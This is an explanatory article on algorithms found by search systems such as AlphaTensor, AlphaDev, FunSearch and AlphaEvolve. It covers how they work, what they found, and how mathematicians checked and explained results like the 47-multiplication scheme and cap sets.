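# How unhuman are machine-found algorithms? AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the checking of their results

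## How search systems find algorithms, and what "unhuman" can mean

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a computation, such as sorting a list or multiplying two tables of numbers. For most of the history of computing, people devised algorithms themselves, sometimes using a machine to work through the cases. Since 2022, Google's AI laboratory, now called Google DeepMind, has published four systems that find algorithms and mathematical objects largely by automatic search: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Experts understood some of the results almost at once, but nobody can say much about why others work, even though they are certainly correct.

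Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, co-authored the paper that introduced FunSearch, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). One of its results concerns cap sets. The strings of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2 can be treated as points of an eight-dimensional grid, and a cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line. FunSearch found one with 512 points, more than any previously known cap set in this grid. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can easily check the result by going through all 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point is never in the set. But in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) wrote that they still had no "satisfying story" of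 why this set is so large, and that there may be none.

The same 2026 paper is mostly about a case that turned out better, a search for pairs of permutations (orderings of *n* items) that score as high as possible on a certain measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve produced a program that generated good pairs for the sizes tried. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the program was about 50 lines long until Ellenberg noticed that it shrinks to about five when *n* is a power of two. The remaining rule is to number the positions from zero, write each number in binary, and read the digits backwards. With eight items, position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4, and the whole ordering is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The other permutation of the pair is the same list in reverse.

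Within a few days the mathematicians understood why the rule works and had proved it for every power of two. The permutations that lie between the two members of the pair form a hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube, and for *n* = 2^*m* its dimension is *m*·2^(*m*−1). For 1,024 items, the hypercube has 5,120 dimensions, while an older general construction guarantees 1,534. By October 2026, *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) had given a second proof.

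### The loop

All four systems repeat the same cycle. A proposer suggests candidates, and an evaluator, usually an ordinary program written by people, checks and scores each one. The system then favours the better candidates and builds on them in the next round.

A small puzzle shows how this kind of search works and how it can get stuck. The task is to join as many pairs of five points as possible with lines, without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses the same puzzle with 50 points to introduce AlphaEvolve. In a simple version of the search, the proposer adds or removes one line at random. The evaluator counts the lines and subtracts a heavy penalty for each forbidden loop, and the search keeps a change only if the score goes up. Suppose the search has joined one point to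 each of the other four. This star scores 4. Any further line closes a triangle, and removing a line lowers the score, so the search is stuck. A pentagon would score 5, because it has five lines and no forbidden loop, but getting there from the star means passing through worse drawings, which the rule does not allow.

Much of the machinery in the real systems is designed to get past stars of this kind. The systems keep many different candidates at once, look several moves ahead, or use a proposer good enough to guess where an improvement lies.

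The method works only on problems where a program can score candidate solutions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe suitable problems as "easy to evaluate" though hard to solve, and finding large cap sets is one example. A short program can't score whether a theory is illuminating. The evaluator's score is also the only standard for judging candidates, so the search favours tidy or familiar solutions only if someone writes that preference into the score or the proposer already tends to produce them.

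### Proposers that learn from play

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outputs that score well, without showing it the right answer. Both are based on AlphaZero, which beat the strongest chess software of its day (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero has two parts that train each other. The first is a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes a board position and returns two things: a probability **p** for each possible move, and a number *v* that estimates how the game will end. The second is a tree search. From the current position it plays out many imaginary continuations, at each step preferring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. The counts of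 how often the search chose each move give a second, better-considered set of probabilities, **π**. AlphaZero plays from these, and the finished game has a result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term pulls the network's prediction towards the actual outcome. The second pulls its initial assessment of the moves towards the result of the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large. A better network improves the search, which in turn produces better training targets for the network.

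AlphaZero began with random parameters and saw no human games, and the evidence on whether its play was alien is mixed. It surpassed the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, but during self-play it also arrived at all twelve of the openings that people play most. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, a selectiveness that Silver and colleagues call "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". So a system can learn without human examples and still arrive at openings that people play, presumably because some moves are good whoever plays them.

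To use this method on a mathematical problem, researchers have to turn the problem into a game. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) describe AlphaTensor's single-player game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. Its rules ensure that every completed game gives a correct algorithm. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned sorting into a game for AlphaDev in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*.

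### Proposers that have read human code

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the proposer is a language model, which is trained to predict text, including a great deal of code that people wrote. Language models produce plausible falsehoods as well as good ideas, but the evaluator discards the failures, so the model can be useful even when most of its proposals are wrong.

The model works inside an evolutionary search. The system keeps a pool of programs, shows the model some of the better ones, prompts it for an improved version, scores the result and adds it to the pool. The model's edits serve as the mutations, but unlike random mutations, they are changes that a programmer would recognise as sensible.

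Searching among programs can bring good solutions closer together. In the puzzle above, the star is the program "join every point to point 0" and the pentagon is "join every point to the next one". A single edit turns one into the other, with no bad drawings in between. Georgiev and colleagues add that elegant objects often have short programs while the countless mediocre ones may not, so the search may favour structure. They offer this as a likely explanation and have not measured it. That preference would also favour results that people can read. But AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for an object instead of describing it, and they report that these programs are hard to interpret, which leaves the object itself to study.

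| Published | System | Proposer | What it searches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AlphaTensor | network with tree search | ways to multiply small matrices |
| June 2023 | AlphaDev | network with tree search | sorting routines made of processor instructions |
| December 2023 | FunSearch | language model | one short function inside a fixed program |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | several language models | whole programs |

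### Formal proof and Lean

A score covers only the cases the evaluator ran. AlphaEvolve's permutations did well at every size the mathematicians tested, which gave them good reason to suspect a general pattern, but it took a proof to cover all the powers of two.

A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step. Many such proofs are written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The theorem and its proof are both written in Lean's notation, and a small trusted core of the software accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic from what is already in place. The reader has to trust only the core and the statement of the theorem, whether a person, a language model or a blind search wrote the proof. Proofs draw on mathlib, a large shared library of established mathematics in checked form.

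In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues tried to go all the way from finding a pattern to checking a proof on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction; the aim is to make them as small as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second Google system called Deep Think wrote an ordinary proof of its size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, so the mathematicians had to check the argument by hand. In November 2026, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) announced teams of AI agents that combine the design of quantum algorithms with formal proof. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*, reported that the resources needed to run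 one arithmetic routine fell by a factor of more than 290, and that the agents proved their circuits correct in Lean.

### An older warning

Writers on AI risk expected strange answers from optimization long before any of these systems existed. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example from biology. Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Michael Wade later created in the laboratory the rare conditions in which selection acts on whole groups, and bred flour beetles for small populations. The adults began eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of limiting their own breeding.

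The essay, also available in an edited version as Read the Sequences' *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, attributes the mistake to how people come up with ideas. People go straight to options they would rank highly instead of listing every option and then ranking them, so "let us all have fewer children" comes to mind and "let us eat the daughters" never does. Natural selection ranks options by a different criterion and searches in a different order. Someone who predicts its solution by asking what they would do learns only about their own preferences. Yudkowsky meant this to apply to AI as well, since an AI given a goal may reach it by means its designers would not have considered.

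A reader objected in the comments that people short of resources have found brutal options, such as enslaving their neighbours and keeping them childless. Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed in the essay that no human would think of cannibalism, only that it would not occur to the reader and had not occurred to those biologists. That claim is narrower than "beyond human imagination" and much easier to defend.

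It is less clear how far the beetle example applies to mathematics. The biologists missed the beetles' solution partly because it is repugnant, but repugnance doesn't keep mathematicians from finding ways to multiply matrices. They overlook things for more ordinary reasons, such as believing there is nothing to find.

### Four questions inside one word

"Unhuman" is a handy label for surprising results like these, but it can mean that a result differs from human work in its form, in how the search found it, or in how hard it is for an expert to follow. A result can differ in one of these ways and not the others, so each needs its own evidence.

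An algorithm can be unhuman in the sense that it looks unlike earlier human work, which one can check by comparing it with the literature. Before AlphaTensor, the only known way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications was to apply Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Fawzi and colleagues used AlphaTensor to find more than 14,000 others that do not have this structure. But AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya set matches a published one everywhere outside a three-dimensional slice. Nobody had given the system that paper, though it may have been in the language model's training data. Impressions are weaker evidence. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an anniversary announcement, chief scientist Jeff Dean calls one of the system's circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the company's next chips. The announcement does not describe the circuit, so outsiders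 cannot judge how odd it is.

*Could people have found it?* In AlphaTensor's launch post, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) wrote of "surpassing the realm of human intuition". Later work makes that look too strong. AlphaTensor had multiplied 4 × 4 matrices in 47 steps, in an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Linz, had never searched for such a method because they thought 49 steps was unbeatable. After AlphaTensor's result, they ran their own conventional search from scratch and found a different 47-step method after a week of computing, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. They needed a computer too, so they didn't do it by intuition alone, but what they had lacked before was a reason to look. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of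 the mathematicians behind the 2025 AlphaEvolve experiments, told Quanta that an expert could probably have got any one of those experiments' results in a few months.

Even a single system's algorithms differ in how well an expert can follow them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the original announcement, describes a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and lists as one of the rule's advantages that engineers can read and debug it. The announcement also presents a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. An expert can follow this method as one follows a long sum, by expanding all the products and confirming that the unwanted terms cancel, without needing to see any plan behind it.

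*Can anyone say why it works?* The cap set shows how much this question differs from the previous one. The FunSearch team read the program that generates it and noticed that the program treats positions counted from the front of each string the same as positions counted from the back. They simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction and found a resemblance to the Hill cap, an older cap set in six dimensions. Experts can therefore check the set, rebuild it and relate it to known cap sets, but they still cannot say why a cap set in eight dimensions can have 512 points. With the permutations, they could explain why the result holds, and that explanation let them extend it from the sizes AlphaEvolve had tried to every power of two.

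## AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication turned into a game

AlphaTensor searches for ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. One of its results led people to an algorithm that works for a problem at any size, with a proof they could follow. Its best-known result is a list of steps that anyone can check, but it comes with no explanation.

The textbook method for multiplying two matrices *A* and *B* pairs each row of *A* with each column of *B*, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For 2 × 2 matrices, the top left entry of the product *C* is *c*₁₁ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁. The other three entries have the same form, so the whole product takes eight multiplications and four additions. Computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, scientific simulations and neural networks.

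### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's 1969 method needs only seven multiplications. The third column of the table gives the values when *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Product | Formula | Example | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ | (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂) | 65 | +*c*₁₁, +*c*₂₂ |
| *m*₂ | (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂)*b*₁₁ | 35 | +*c*₂₁, −*c*₂₂ |
| *m*₃ | *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) | −2 | +*c*₁₂, +*c*₂₂ |
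| *m*₄ | *a*₂₂(*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁) | 8 | +*c*₁₁, +*c*₂₁ |
| *m*₅ | (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂ | 24 | −*c*₁₁, +*c*₁₂ |
| *m*₆ | (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂) | 22 | +*c*₂₂ |
| *m*₇ | (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂) | −30 | +*c*₁₁ |

The top right entry, for instance, is *m*₃ + *m*₅ = −2 + 24 = 22, and the textbook method also gives 1·6 + 2·8 = 22. Written out, *m*₃ + *m*₅ is *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the textbook formula. A reader can confirm the other three entries in the same way and still have no idea how anyone would think of these seven products, so formulas found by people can be opaque too.

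Strassen's method uses 18 additions where the textbook method uses four, so it saves no work on two small matrices of numbers. It saves work when the entries are themselves matrices. If two large matrices are each cut into four blocks and the blocks are treated as entries, the method needs seven multiplications of half-size matrices instead of eight. Adding two large matrices takes far less computation than multiplying them, so avoiding one multiplication makes up for many additions. The same method can then be used to compute each of the seven products. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of halving lead to 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications of single numbers, compared with 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, for the textbook method.

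The same reasoning works for any scheme that multiplies *n* × *n* matrices with *R* multiplications. Each round divides the size by *n* and multiplies the number of products by *R*. With *k* rounds, the scheme multiplies matrices of size *N* = *n*^*k* using *R*^*k* multiplications, which equals *N* to the power log_*n*(*R*). The additions do not change this exponent if *R* is larger than *n*². The exponent is log₂ 7, about 2.81, for Strassen's scheme and 3 for the textbook method.

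The recursion works only if the scheme never swaps a factor from *A* with a factor from *B*, because *XY* and *YX* usually differ for matrices. An older method by Shmuel Winograd multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications, but Fawzi and colleagues point out that it doesn't work on blocks because it depends on such swaps. AlphaEvolve's method also uses 48 multiplications but doesn't need the swaps, so it can be used on blocks.

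### A scheme as a sum of cubes

AlphaTensor works with these schemes in another notation, based on a block of numbers called a tensor. For 2 × 2 matrices, the tensor is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 cells, with one direction for the four entries of *A*, one for those of *B* and one for those of *C*. A cell contains 1 if the textbook formula for its entry of *C* includes the product of its entries of *A* and *B*, and 0 otherwise. Eight cells contain 1, including the one for *a*₁₁, *b*₁₂ and *c*₁₂. The tensor for *n* × *n* matrices, *T*ₙ, has *n*² cells along each edge.

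Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to three lists of numbers, or vectors. The vector **u** gives the amount of each entry of *A* in the first factor, **v** does the same for *B* and the second factor, and **w** gives the amount of the product that goes into each entry of *C*. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, Strassen's *m*₃ becomes

**u** = (1, 0, 0, 0), **v** = (0, 1, 0, −1), **w** = (0, 1, 0, 1).

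Filling every cell with the product of the matching numbers from the three vectors gives a new cube, written **u** ⊗ **v** ⊗ **w** and called a rank-one tensor. The cube for *m*₃ has four nonzero cells. One of them is wanted, since *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ belongs in *c*₁₂. The other three put terms where they do not belong, and the remaining six products have to cancel them. A scheme with *R* multiplications is correct exactly when its cubes add up to the target:

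*T*ₙ = **u**⁽¹⁾ ⊗ **v**⁽¹⁾ ⊗ **w**⁽¹⁾ + … + **u**⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ **v**⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ **w**⁽ᴿ⁾.

The smallest *R* for which this is possible is the rank of the tensor. A computer can quickly find the rank of a matrix, but finding the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, which means nobody has a fast general method and most computer scientists believe there is none. When Fawzi and colleagues published AlphaTensor in 2022, nobody knew the rank of even the tensor for 3 × 3 matrix multiplication.

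### How a game goes

The game begins with the target tensor as its board. On each move AlphaTensor picks three vectors, with entries from a fixed set such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and subtracts their cube from the board:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ − **u**⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ **v**⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ **w**⁽ᵗ⁾.

The aim is to bring every cell to zero in as few moves as possible. When every cell is zero, the subtracted cubes add up to the starting tensor, which is the condition for a correct scheme, so completing a game also proves that its scheme is correct.

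Suppose AlphaTensor plays *m*₃ first on the 2 × 2 board. The move clears one cell but puts nonzero numbers into three cells that held 0, so the board goes from eight nonzero cells to ten. The textbook moves each clear one cell without filling any others, but they take eight moves. A player who judged positions by the number of nonzero cells would reject *m*₃, even though it belongs to an optimal seven-move game. This is the same trap as the star in the five-point puzzle, and it is why AlphaTensor needs to look ahead.

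Fawzi and colleagues set the reward at −1 for every move, so a seven-move game scores −7. They also capped the number of moves, because a weak player might otherwise go on forever. If the board is not empty at the cap, AlphaTensor loses further points, equal to an upper limit on the number of moves still needed to empty it. The program finds this limit by cutting the leftover cube into flat slices and adding up their ranks, which are easy to compute. Reaching the cap is therefore never an advantage, and a game that is almost finished by then loses fewer points than one that is far from finished.

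### Training the player

Each move in the 4 × 4 game sets 48 numbers, with five choices for each, so there are more than 10³³ possible moves, compared with a few hundred at most in chess or Go. Like AlphaZero, AlphaTensor combines a network with tree search. No network could rate that many moves one by one, so AlphaTensor's network proposes a sample of promising moves, and the search considers only these.

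AlphaTensor also differs from AlphaZero in how it judges positions. Its network predicts a range of final scores, and the search uses the optimistic end of that range instead of the average. This would be reckless against an opponent in a board game, but here bad games do no harm because a mathematician needs only one excellent game.

Finding the pieces of a tensor is hard, but building a tensor from known pieces only takes addition. Fawzi and colleagues therefore made 5 million puzzles by drawing random vectors and adding up their cubes, and trained the network to recover the vectors from each sum. The network does see right answers in this part of its training, but only to invented problems. Training on these puzzles together with the real game worked much better than training on either alone, even though random tensors have different properties from those of matrix multiplication.

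The last part of the method is a change of basis, which describes the matrices through fixed mixtures of their entries. No information is lost, just as giving the first of two numbers and their sum conveys both numbers. The board looks different but has the same rank, and any solution converts back into a scheme for the original entries. The team generated 100,000 random changes of basis and had AlphaTensor play in all of them, and it had to succeed in only one.

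AlphaTensor could write only numbers from −2 to 2, but some of its 49-multiplication schemes for 4 × 4 matrices contain −3 and −4. Those coefficients appeared when the program converted the schemes back from the disguises that the engineers had added to make the search more varied. A mathematician who didn't know this might well take them for a sign of alien taste.

A single network learned all the sizes up to 5 × 5 together, including rectangular ones, and what it learned on one size helped it on others. Training took about a week, with 1,600 machines playing games. The training data included no matrix multiplication schemes designed by people, although people had designed the game, chosen the permitted numbers and decided what to reward.

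### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme and a well-known 3 × 3 scheme by Julian Laderman. Mathematicians had already proved that simple symmetries turn any seven-multiplication scheme for 2 × 2 matrices into any other, so any search that gets down to seven multiplications will find Strassen's scheme or an equivalent one.

AlphaTensor's record scheme for 4 × 4 matrices takes 47 multiplications, while Strassen's scheme applied twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. The record scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Cancelling is easier there because an unwanted term disappears when it is added twice, without a minus sign. Used recursively, the scheme lowers the exponent for this arithmetic from 2.81 to 2.778.

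Fawzi and colleagues tried to make the 47-multiplication schemes work for ordinary numbers by changing each 1 to either +1 or −1. They used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be met, and it proved that no choice of signs works. It proved the same for AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication schemes for 5 × 5 matrices. The solver ruled out only the schemes AlphaTensor had found, so a different scheme with 47 multiplications might still exist for ordinary numbers.

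AlphaTensor also broke records in ordinary arithmetic. The best known method for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix had used 80 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found one that uses 76. The team combined AlphaTensor's small schemes into larger ones and improved on the best known multiplication counts for more than 70 sizes, with dimensions up to 12.

Symmetries can make the same 49-multiplication scheme look different, so the team compared more than 50,000 schemes using quantities that no symmetry can alter. At least 14,235 of the schemes were different from one another by this test.

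Most of the schemes are also untidy. Only about 0.2 per cent have cyclic symmetry, meaning that they stay the same when *A*, *B* and *C* trade places in rotation. The schemes have between 455 and 636 nonzero coefficients, whereas Strassen's formulas applied twice have 432. On a standard measure of how much rounding errors can grow, they range from 136 to 1,046, compared with 144 for Strassen's method. AlphaTensor's score did not depend on any of these properties, so it did not favour tidier schemes.

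These schemes differ in form from what people had written. But people had only one 49-multiplication scheme because they had built it from a smaller one, so the comparison is between one deliberately constructed scheme and a large sample of the others that exist. As far as Fawzi and colleagues knew, no earlier search program had handled 4 × 4 matrices. Kauers and Moosbauer did so soon afterwards with a conventional search, which moves from scheme to scheme by small exchanges called flips.

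The 47-multiplication scheme, which Fawzi and colleagues print in full, is a list of products followed by instructions for adding them up into the 16 entries of the answer. It includes no explanation of why 47 products are enough and no hint of what to do for 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 matrices.

### A pattern that people could read

The result for skew-symmetric matrices was quite different. In such a matrix, the entry in row *j* and column *i* is the negative of the entry in row *i* and column *j*, and the diagonal is zero. The task is to multiply an *n* × *n* matrix of this kind by a vector **b**. Earlier algorithms needed about *n*² multiplications.

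AlphaTensor solved the problem for *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Fawzi and colleagues drew the four solutions as coloured grids, saw the same arrangement growing with *n*, wrote down the rule for every *n* and proved it correct. The rule uses one product for each pair of rows *i* < *j*:

*w*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ(*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ).

Row *i* of the answer contains the term *a*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ, and row *j* contains −*a*ᵢⱼ*b*ᵢ. The product *w*ᵢⱼ is the sum of these two terms, so one multiplication is used in both rows. It also adds an unwanted term to each row, −*a*ᵢⱼ*b*ᵢ in row *i* and *a*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ in row *j*. All the unwanted terms in row *i* are multiples of *b*ᵢ, so they can be removed by adding a single correction, *q*ᵢ, which is *b*ᵢ times the sum of row *i* of the matrix.

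That makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 products for the pairs and *n* corrections. All the *w*'s and *q*'s together add up to zero, so the last *q* follows from the rest and needs no multiplication. The total is (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2, or roughly half of *n*². For *n* = 10 it is 54 multiplications, compared with 90 for the direct method. There is little room for improvement, since the matrix has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 independent entries and each must be used.

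This algorithm needs only school algebra once it is written down. AlphaTensor found the first cases through a search that no person would carry out, but people can understand both the form of the result and why it works. The researchers could probably generalise from those cases because they had four neighbouring sizes and could see what stayed the same from one to the next. The 47-multiplication scheme is not part of such a series.

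In another experiment, AlphaTensor rediscovered a known method. Cyclic convolution combines two lists of numbers by sliding one around the other, and the standard tool for it is the discrete Fourier transform. Working in arithmetic modulo 17, AlphaTensor found exactly this transform and its inverse for each of three list lengths. The method is optimal, and AlphaTensor found it even at the largest length, 8, where it had about 10²⁹ possible moves to choose from.

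### Rewarding speed instead of counting

Theorists count multiplications, but that number is only a rough guide to how long a chip takes. Fawzi and colleagues therefore added a second reward to a version of the game. Whenever AlphaTensor completed a correct scheme, the system ran it on a real chip and deducted points in proportion to the time it took. They used an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and a TPU v2, one of Google's chips for machine learning. The test multiplied matrices with 8,192 rows, each cut into 16 blocks of 2,048 rows. The scheme determined which combinations of blocks to multiply, and the chip's ordinary software multiplied them.

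The winning schemes had the same 49 multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice. They had *more* additions, and they were faster.

Extra additions mean more arithmetic, but they can add little running time on these chips. Adding two large blocks mostly consists of fetching numbers from memory and writing the results back, and XLA, the compiler that translated the schemes into instructions for the chip, can merge several additions into one pass over the data. AlphaTensor's schemes broke the work into operations that XLA could merge well. The only information AlphaTensor received about the compiler or the chip was the running times.

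The schemes were faster on other large matrix sizes too, but each lost some of its advantage on the chip it was not tuned for. A person who designed schemes by counting operations would have rejected them. The explanation lies in XLA's merging rules rather than in any insight into matrices, so someone who knew those rules would find the schemes less strange.

### The exponent is 9/4

AlphaTensor's game concerns matrices of a fixed size, whereas theorists mostly want to know how the work grows as matrices become larger without limit. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) defines the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, as the smallest power of *n* that bounds the growth of the rank of *T*ₙ, up to arbitrarily small margins. Every scheme for a fixed size gives an upper bound on ω of log_*n*(*R*). AlphaTensor's bound of 2.778 was well above the record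 of about 2.371, which theorists had reached by indirect methods that do not lead to usable programs. ω cannot be below 2, because any method has to produce *n*² entries, and many researchers expect it to be exactly 2.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, according to proofs OpenAI released in 2026. Its AI-generated proofs brought the upper bound below 2.258 in late September and to 2.25 in early October. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November the company released a proof that no method can do better, with the value of the exponent formalized in Lean. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model wrote most of the collection these papers belong to, and the average result in it took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.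 AlphaTensor finds multiplication schemes by playing a game for a score, whereas this model wrote mathematical arguments.

OpenAI's argument for the ceiling established that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Within a month, Pass (2026) supplied the construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Its basic trick applies when a polynomial *A* has to be multiplied by *c* + 1 others, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. The method multiplies *A* by the *c* differences *P*ⱼ − *zP*ⱼ₊₁ instead, where the factor *z* shifts a polynomial along by one place. Shifting the results suitably and adding them cancels everything in the middle, as in Strassen's *m*₃ + *m*₅. Only the first and the last product remain, at opposite ends, with a gap between them if *c* is large enough. The first product and the differences then yield all the others in turn, and the gap has room for the middle part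 of one more product. The method therefore gets *c* + 2 results from *c* multiplications, but with slightly longer inputs.

Pass repeats and combines this trick to get a scheme like Strassen's, which multiplies matrices of *v* × *v* blocks using a fixed number of products *r*, with log_*v*(*r*) as close to 9/4 as one likes. In AlphaTensor's terms, this is a finished game on an enormous board. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that it has an advantage only for matrices too large to occur in practice.

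Other researchers took up the result just as quickly. Amanov and colleagues extended the upper bound of 9/4 to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). They also showed that the ingredients of the proof could not lower it further. Shpilka (2026) published another account in the same month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Experts explained and rebuilt this machine's argument within weeks, but they have not been able to do the same for AlphaTensor's list of 47 products, although it is far shorter.

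The November proof is 111 pages long and harder to follow. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4, then uses that algorithm to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm can exist. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more shocked that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2 than he was by the value itself. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in the field.

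The theorem changes almost nothing for small matrices. Maier reports that besides the exponent, OpenAI's paper gives a minimum for each size of at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For 2 × 2 matrices that comes to 3, though the true minimum is 7. An older lower bound by Markus Bläser, roughly 2.5*n*², is stronger until the matrices have about 600 rows. For 4 × 4 matrices the new formula gives a minimum of only 12, which doesn't help determine whether 47 can be beaten.

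## AlphaDev: sorting routines built one processor instruction at a time

AlphaDev applies AlphaTensor's method to short computer programs, and its best-known results are routines that sort three, four or five numbers. These matter because a program that sorts a long list usually splits it repeatedly, then runs a small routine on each short piece. The routines are also far easier to follow than AlphaTensor's 47 products. Within a week of the announcement, a programmer had explained the main discovery line by line.

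### Sorting three numbers on a processor

A processor works on numbers in registers, a small set of storage slots that each hold one number. A sorting program loads numbers from memory into registers, rearranges them and stores them back. AlphaDev wrote its programs for x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make for most desktop computers. A *move* instruction copies a number from one place to another and leaves the original where it was. A *compare* instruction checks which of two numbers is larger and records the result in a flag. A *conditional move* copies a number only if the flag holds a particular result.

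A programmer would more naturally write "if B is larger than C, swap them". Compilers often turn this into a jump, which skips the swap when the numbers are already in order. Modern processors start on later instructions before they have finished earlier ones, so they have to predict which way a jump will go, and a wrong prediction wastes work. A conditional move needs no prediction and, as *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2019) explains, takes the same number of processor cycles whether or not it copies anything.

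A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that sorts any input of a given size. For three numbers A, B and C, one such network puts B and C in order, then A and C, then A and B. It turns 9, 8, 7 into 9, 7, 8, then 8, 7, 9, then 7, 8, 9. The network makes the same three comparisons whatever the numbers are, so it suits conditional moves.

On an x86 processor, each compare-and-swap takes four instructions: a copy that keeps a number from being lost, a compare and two conditional moves. The human benchmark that AlphaDev had to beat for sorting three numbers was 18 instructions, made up of three loads, twelve instructions for the network's three compare-and-swaps, and three stores.

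People had been working on code of this kind for years. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, found that sorting networks were much faster in practice, even though counting comparisons and swaps predicted no real advantage. They were faster because their code needs no jumps and processors can run several of its instructions at once. The 2019 work went further and used handwritten conditional moves where the compiler failed to produce them.

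### The assembly game

AlphaDev begins each game with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction to the end. The state of the game is the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. For three numbers, 13 inputs cover every possible order, including ties.

One part of the reward measures correctness by comparing the program's outputs with the sorted lists. The other part is either a penalty for each added instruction or a score based on the program's running time. The game ends after a limited number of moves. Unlike AlphaTensor's game, it can end with an incorrect result, and a single wrong instruction can ruin a program.

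AlphaDev's network processes the instructions with a transformer, the design behind language models, and the register and memory contents with a second component. It predicts separately how correct and how fast the finished program will be. Because the search relies on the predicted speed, Mankowitz and colleagues had to time fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs it generated. They ran each of these on 10,000 random inputs on several machines and took the fifth percentile of the measured times, because they assumed that interference from other work on the machine mostly makes a program look slower.

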